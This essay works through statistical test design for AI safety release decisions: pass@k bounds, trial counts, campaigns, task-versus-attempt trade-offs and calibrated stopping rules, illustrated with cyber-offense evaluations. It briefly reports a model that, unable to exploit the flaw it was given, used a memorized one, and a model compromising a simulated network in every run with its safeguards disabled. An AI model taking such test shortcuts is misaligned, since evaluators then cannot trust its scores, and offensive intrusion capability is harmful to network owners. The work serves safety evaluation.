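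The Critical definition concerns whether the model can do such things, and these successes show that it can. They don't give a success rate, and it isn't obvious what counts as an attempt, since each trial could involve up to 64 copies of the agent working in parallel.

SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, shows the difference between the two measures. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Its actual gain was much smaller, which means many tasks were nearly out of its reach, so luck on the first attempt can't explain Astra's lead at four.

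ExploitBench is less informative, because Astra scored 100% when a single success in five attempts earned full credit. OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the published flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another it had memorized instead. Any-success scores are especially sensitive to this problem, because extra attempts give a model more chances to find such a shortcut.

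The Astra card also includes an estimate of the kind Irregular proposed. Across its tests, Irregular put Astra's cost per success at about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. An attacker with many targets could then expect about three times as many successes for the same money. The estimate reflects both Astra's higher success rate and its use of fewer tokens per run, and it would change if the two models' actual token prices differed.

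OpenAI released the successor GPT-6.2 on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The model broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its 12th run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

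With 12 successes in 12 attempts, p is above about 76% at the usual confidence level. At that rate, the expected cost per success is close to the cost of a single run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with it.

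This is the first result here that would matter to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Against such a model, shutting the attacker out after a failure achieves little, because most attempts succeed. Even if every failure had a 20% chance of ending the campaign, a model with p = 76% would eventually succeed 94% of the time. Defenders would have to lower p by noticing and stopping an attempt during the hours it takes. A test without defenders can't measure how often they would do so.

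## A test plan worked through: how the target sets the number of trials

Twelve trials can be enough to show that success is likely, if all twelve succeed, but a release test usually has to show that success is unlikely. The number of trials this takes depends on how many attempts the actor gets.

In this hypothetical plan, a company wants to release a model without extra safeguards. Its rule is that a certain kind of attacker using the model must have less than a 10% chance of completing one dangerous task, which is to break into a simulated company network and copy a marked file.

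### From the actor to the decision rule

The actor is a small criminal group with no specialist staff and $1,000 to spend on running the model. A run costs up to $100, so the group can afford ten runs, and k = 10. The test is stricter because the plan leaves out the chance that a failed attempt gets the group caught.

An attempt is one run that starts from a fresh copy of the network with a new random seed and ends when the agent copies the file or has spent $100.

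Counting attempts at single steps instead of complete runs can greatly change the result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test of a four-step task. The evaluators had run each of two early Gemini models ten times per step, starting from a prepared state, and every run failed. For either model, the 40 failures give 97.5% confidence that an actor with 166 complete tries has less than a 1% chance of success. If the actor can keep its progress after a failure, the same 40 failures support that bound for only ten attempts at single steps.

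Showing the first result with complete runs alone would take about 61,000 runs. The saving comes from multiplying four small probabilities, and it depends on the prepared states being no harder than the ones an agent reaches by itself and on there being no other route to the goal. The test doesn't check these assumptions, so the plan uses complete runs.

A program judges each run by checking whether the marked file has left the network, and a person reviews every success it reports. The company also needs to know that its set-up can produce a success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, which is a model already known to have the ability being tested. If even that model fails, the agent software or the network is probably broken, and failures by the new model mean little.

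The plan also fixes the sampling settings, because the best settings for one attempt may be poor for ten. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many words of a text in parallel. They found that a common setting raised pass@1 but made pass@k level off early.

The estimand is then pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts at this task succeeds, with this agent, these settings and this judge. The model passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for pass@10 is below 10%. Under this rule, a model whose true risk is 10% or more passes at most 5% of the time.

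### 29, 285 or 2,844 trials

Suppose every trial fails. For a model exactly at the limit, k attempts all fail with probability 0.9, so one attempt fails with probability 0.9^(1/k) and n trials all fail with probability 0.9^(n/k). The plan needs this to be at most 5%:

0.9^(n/k) ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(0.9), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ k · ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.43k

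The table rounds up to whole trials and adds two limits on pass^5.

| What the test has to show | Largest p allowed | Trials needed, all failing |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 below 10% | 10% | 29 |
| pass@10 below 10% | 1.05% | 285 |
| pass@100 below 10% | 0.105% | 2,844 |
| pass^5 below 10% | 63% | 4 |
| pass^5 below 50% | 87% | 2 |

If the judge misses one success in ten, the 285 trials become 317.

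Because n is proportional to k, the company has to spend about 28 times as much on the test as the actor can spend on the attack. Against the group with $1,000, that is up to $28,500. Against an actor with $1 million, it would be about $28 million, and the company would need another kind of evidence. The multiple falls as the limit rises, from 298 for a limit of 1% to 4.3 for a limit of 50%.

The last row of the table uses a limit on pass^5, which someone might borrow from customer service, where an agent that can't succeed five times in a row is unreliable. Two trials that both fail are enough to meet this limit, because a model at the limit succeeds 87% of the time and would fail twice in a row only 1.7% of the time. But after two failures, p could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence, and an attacker with five attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed. A low pass^5 shows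 that the model is unreliable, but it gives little assurance of safety when an attacker needs only one success.

### Leaving room for a success

A test that allows no successes will often fail a safe model. If the true p is 0.1%, the group's risk within ten attempts is 1%, a tenth of the limit, but there is still a 25% chance of at least one success in 285 trials. Allowing one or two successes makes the test less likely to fail a safe model but requires more trials.

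| Successes allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true risk is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 75% | 24% |
| 1 | 451 | 92% | 34% |
| 2 | 599 | 98% | 42% |

The same choice arises when the aim is to certify that something works. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) set a target of a 99% chance of reading a very long input without error. Certifying this takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if one failure is allowed. The researchers fixed the random seeds before the run.

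Ten attempts by a real group would not be independent, because the group would learn from its failures. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last.

In this plan, a campaign is ten attempts in a row by an agent that keeps notes on its failures. By the first row of the earlier table, if 29 campaigns are run and all fail, a campaign has less than a 10% chance of success. This takes 290 runs, only five more than the 285 needed with separate attempts, and the attempts within a campaign no longer need to be independent. Allowing one successful campaign raises the number of campaigns needed to 46, or 460 runs.

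Given this large advantage, I see little reason to test separate attempts if the company can run a campaign. The campaigns must still be independent of each other, and an agent with notes may learn less than a human expert would.

### When the company wants an estimate

A company may also want to know how large the risk is, for example to track it from one model to the next. The required precision then sets the number of trials.

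A small error in p changes pass@k by that error times the slope of the curve, which is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k, or k(1 − p)^(k − 1). The standard error of the observed success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying the two gives

SE(pass@k) ≈ k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 1% and k = 100, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is 37, so an error of 0.1 points in p becomes an error of 3.7 points in pass@100. For a standard error of 5 points in pass@100, n has to be about 5,400 trials.

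Estimating p itself with the same standard error of 5 points takes only four trials at p = 1%, but the result is useless for the decision. That error is small for a rate near 50%, but here it is five times p. All four trials fail 96% of the time, and the estimated risk is then zero at any k, although the true pass@100 is 63%. One success would instead give an estimated p of 25% and an estimated pass@100 of almost 100%. Even after four failures, p could be as high as 53% at the usual confidence level.

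Nobody knows p before the test, so a careful plan uses the p that needs the most trials, which is 1/(2k).

| Target, with a standard error of 5 points | Trials if p = 1% | Trials in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4 | 100 |
| pass@10 | about 330 | about 750 |
| pass@100 | about 5,400 | about 7,400 |

The formula is an approximation that underestimates the error when n is close to k. For p = 5% and k = 10, it gives 31 points with 20 trials, where the exact value is 32, and 43 points with 10 trials, where the exact value is 49. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives exact variances for the unbiased estimators of both pass@k and pass^k. It also warns that if no trial succeeds, putting the observed rate of zero into either formula gives a standard error of zero. In that case, the evaluator should report the upper confidence limit instead.

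Comparing two models takes far more trials than ruling out a given rate for one. By Kaur's figures, 299 clean trials rule out a 1% rate, but it takes about 3,700 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### More tasks or more attempts

A real release decision will rarely depend on one task, so the evaluator first has to decide whether the claim is about the listed tasks or a wider population of similar tasks. Enough attempts on each task can make the error in a claim about the list as small as needed, but a claim about the population would remain uncertain even if the success rate on every listed task were known exactly, because the unlisted tasks may have different rates.

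The hierarchical framework separates these two sources of error. Let M be the number of tasks, drawn at random from the population, and let N be the number of attempts on each. Let τ² be the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and let q be the average of p(1 − p). The variance of the average success rate is then

τ²/M + q/(MN)

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

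The framework's worked example has 20 tasks with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts on each. The standard error is 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of 2.93. Running 100 attempts on each task would shrink the 2.5-point figure further but would hardly change the 7.3-point standard error.

Survey statisticians make the same correction with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same group. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would provide about as much information. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is one third. With 20 attempts per task, the design effect is then 7.3, so the 400 attempts provide about as much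 information as 55 independent ones.

Attempts at a single task can also form groups if they share a prompt template, a prepared state or a random seed. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number. A shared seed can be worse. If the company makes 285 attempts, five with each of 57 seeds, and the same seed always produces the same run, it has really made only 57 attempts. If they all fail, the upper limit on pass@10 is 41%, compared with 10% for 285 independent attempts.

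The framework leaves to future work how to divide a fixed budget between tasks and attempts, but the answer is simple when every attempt fails. The table covers that case and assumes that the claim is about the average pass@100 over a population of tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts on each | Total attempts | 95% upper limit on average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 | 1 | 2,844 | 10% |
| 285 | 10 | 2,850 | 10% |
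| 29 | 100 | 2,900 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 95% |

When the evaluator makes at most k attempts per task, only the total number of attempts matters, because the unsafe model most likely to pass the test has the same small success probability p on every task. An attempt on any task is then equally useful. Beyond k attempts per task, the unsafe model most likely to pass always succeeds on a tenth of tasks and never on the rest. Repeating a task reveals nothing new about such a model, so only adding tasks helps.

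Current tests often have too few tasks. The computer-use test in Anthropic's system cards has 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. Even if no attempt had succeeded, the upper limit for a wider population of scenarios would have been 19%.

If the evaluator expects some successes, the unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts per task, and any further attempts are usually best used on new tasks. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 attempts to estimate the average pass@10 for the earlier population, in which half the tasks have p = 9.9% and half have 0.1%. Ten attempts on each of 1,000 tasks give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while 100 attempts on each of 100 tasks give 3.3. If the evaluator can't run k attempts per task, the remaining option is a model that pools information across tasks, such as the one in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*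 (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues), with all the risks of extrapolation.

More attempts on the same tasks are most useful for comparing two models, because the differences between tasks largely cancel. The hierarchical framework uses 104 banking tasks to compare a Qwen model before and after further training. The success rates were 47.9% and 62.4%, each with a standard error of at least three points, but the standard error of the gap was only 1.2 points. Over all five business areas tested, the gain was statistically significant at pass@1 but not at pass@5 or pass@20. A company worried about an actor with 20 attempts would have no evidence from this test that the training changed the risk.

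The remaining uncertainty in such a comparison comes mostly from noise between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the share solved in a single run still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites that paper's power analysis, in which detecting a gain of 2 points took about nine runs and detecting a gain half that size took four times as many, about 36.

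These calculations require an estimate of how much tasks differ. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) recommends taking this estimate from a pilot study, past records or another source chosen in advance. It adds that the number of tasks needed depends on how the evaluator defines the decision.

### Stopping early and adding trials

Trials cost money, so evaluators like to stop at the first success. If no successes are allowed, this does no harm to the decision, because the model has already failed. It does spoil the estimate of p. If the first success comes on attempt N, the plain success fraction is 1/N, and its average over many repetitions of the test is

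−p · ln(p) / (1 − p)

At p = 1%, that is 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate, because early successes produce very high fractions that late successes can't offset.

Pooling many tasks can reverse the error. Suppose the evaluator makes up to 100 attempts at each of the tasks with p = 9.9% and 0.1%, stopping at the first success. The easy tasks take about ten attempts each and the hard ones about 95, so most attempts are on hard tasks. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 1%, although the average p is 5%.

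The share of tasks broken within each number of attempts has neither problem, provided the judge is reliable. *Fair ASR* (2026) stops each attack at its first success and reports that share at every budget up to the maximum. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats the same data as times to a first success and uses survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. For each attempt, the evaluator divides the number of tasks broken on that attempt by the number still unbroken just before it. This gives the success rate for attackers who have failed so far, which can rise or fall as they continue. The evaluator counts tasks that reach the maximum without a success as unbroken for every attempt they received.

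Adding trials after a bad result is more dangerous than stopping early. Suppose the company planned 285 trials with no successes allowed and sees one. A 451-trial plan would allow one success, so the company runs another 166 trials and passes the model if none succeeds. Either rule alone would pass a model at the limit no more than 5% of the time, but using the second as a fallback for the first raises this to 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out more generally that a rule needs its own calibration if it is chosen after seeing data or can also pass a model after some successes.

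That calibration is not hard if the company does it beforehand. For example, it could run 351 trials and pass the model if none succeeds. If exactly one succeeds, it runs another 123 and passes the model if all of those fail. A model at the limit then has just under a 5% chance of passing by either route. This plan takes 66 more trials in the best case.

For a company that wants to look at the results after every trial, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an interval that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. After n trials, it extends on either side of the observed rate by

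√( ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. It is badly suited to rare events. With δ = 5% and no successes at all, it takes about 29,000 trials to show that p is below 1.05%, because the formula allows for as much noise as a rate near 50% would produce.

A likelihood ratio does the same job about a hundred times faster. The company compares the hypothesis that p is a tenth of the 1.05% limit with the hypothesis that p is at the limit. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favor of the lower rate by 1.0095, and each success divides it by ten. If the model's true rate is at or above the limit, the ratio has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can check as often as it likes and pass the model when the ratio reaches 20. That takes 316 trials with no successes, 560 with one and 804 with two. The plan should also set a maximum number of trials,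 because the test could otherwise run almost indefinitely for a model near the limit.

Bayesian methods seem to avoid the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the starting assumption, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, 284 failures in a row give a 95% probability that pass@10 is below 10%, which is almost the same number of failures as before.

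But this probability is an average over the models that the starting assumption describes. It doesn't limit how often a model exactly at the threshold will pass, and with two looks at the data, such a model would pass about 7.6% of the time here as well. A regulator who wants that limit needs a calibrated stopping rule, whatever statistics the company uses. The paper also warns that early stopping assumes that tasks come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the test. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle tasks but doesn't do so by default.

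### Choosing k before the results

If k is chosen after the test, a developer with a clean record can usually find a value at which the model passes, and a critic can always find one at which it doesn't. For example, after 100 failures in a row, the model is within the 10% limit at k = 3 but not at k = 4. Comparisons are just as sensitive to how attempts are counted. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, two attacks swapped places when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

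The survey *EvalSafetyGap* advises evaluators to fix a sequence of attempt budgets before the test and report results at each one. It also recommends reporting the per-attempt rate, confidence intervals, a check on whether the attempts were really different, and the rule for what happens after an early success. The survey's audit of public evidence on ten models found published success rates for single attempts for seven models and for a hundred attempts for only two.

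For a single task with independent attempts, reporting the whole curve requires no extra trials and no correction for multiple comparisons, because every point is calculated from the same upper limit on p. After 285 failures in a row, the limits are as follows.

| Attempts the actor has | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 10 | just under 10% |
| 30 | 27% |
| 100 | 65% |

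A reader who thinks the group could make 100 attempts can see that the test provides very little evidence about that case. The company still has to name one value of k for the decision, because otherwise it could choose whichever point on the curve is convenient.

### The case for reporting p alone

Some researchers, including Hariri and colleagues, would leave k out and report only the underlying success rate with its uncertainty. A single rate is simple, and readers can compare it across tests that would otherwise have used different budgets. It also avoids the weakest part of the plan above, which is guessing how much the actor will spend. Nobody knows what a criminal group will spend, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to guess low.

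For one task, anyone can convert p to pass@k, and a limit of 1.05% on p is the same rule as a limit of 10% on pass@10. But choosing the 1.05% limit, and the number of trials needed to test it, requires an assumption about how many attempts the actor gets. A company that runs 29 trials and reports "p below 10%" has run a test that is adequate only for an actor with one attempt. Stating that assumption would make it easier for others to challenge.

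Across many tasks, the average p isn't enough, because models with the same average can differ widely at larger k, as Gemini and Grok did on Bank-World. The best answer to both sides is to publish the number of trials and successes for every task, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Companies rarely do this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Even that result left unclear whether a trial was a prompt or a response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. If the four cases were prompts that each produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

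### The plan in words

The specimen below uses campaigns, allows one success and fixes everything that the company might later be tempted to change.

> This test decides whether the company may release Model M, version 1.0, without extra cyber safeguards. The modelled actor is a small group with no specialist staff and $1,000 to spend on the model. An attempt is one run on a fresh copy of the test network, with a new random seed, and ends when the agent copies the marked file or has spent $100. A campaign is a series of up to ten attempts that stops at the first confirmed success. The agent can read its own notes from earlier attempts in the same campaign, but campaigns share no notes or seeds. We want to know the probability that a campaign contains at least one success. We will first confirm that a stronger model can complete the task in the same set-up, then run 46 campaigns with the agent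 software and sampling settings in the appendix. A program will score each attempt, and a reviewer will check every reported success and 50 randomly chosen failures. The model passes if no more than one campaign succeeds. We will run all 46 even if two succeed early, and we will not add campaigns or change the limit, the settings or the number of attempts after testing begins. We will repeat an attempt only if someone who has not seen its score confirms a technical fault. We will publish the outcome of every attempt in order, and the share of campaigns that succeeded within one, three and ten attempts, with 95% confidence intervals. A pass means that, at 95% confidence, this actor has less than a 10% chance of completing this task. It does not cover actors with more than ten attempts, or other tasks.
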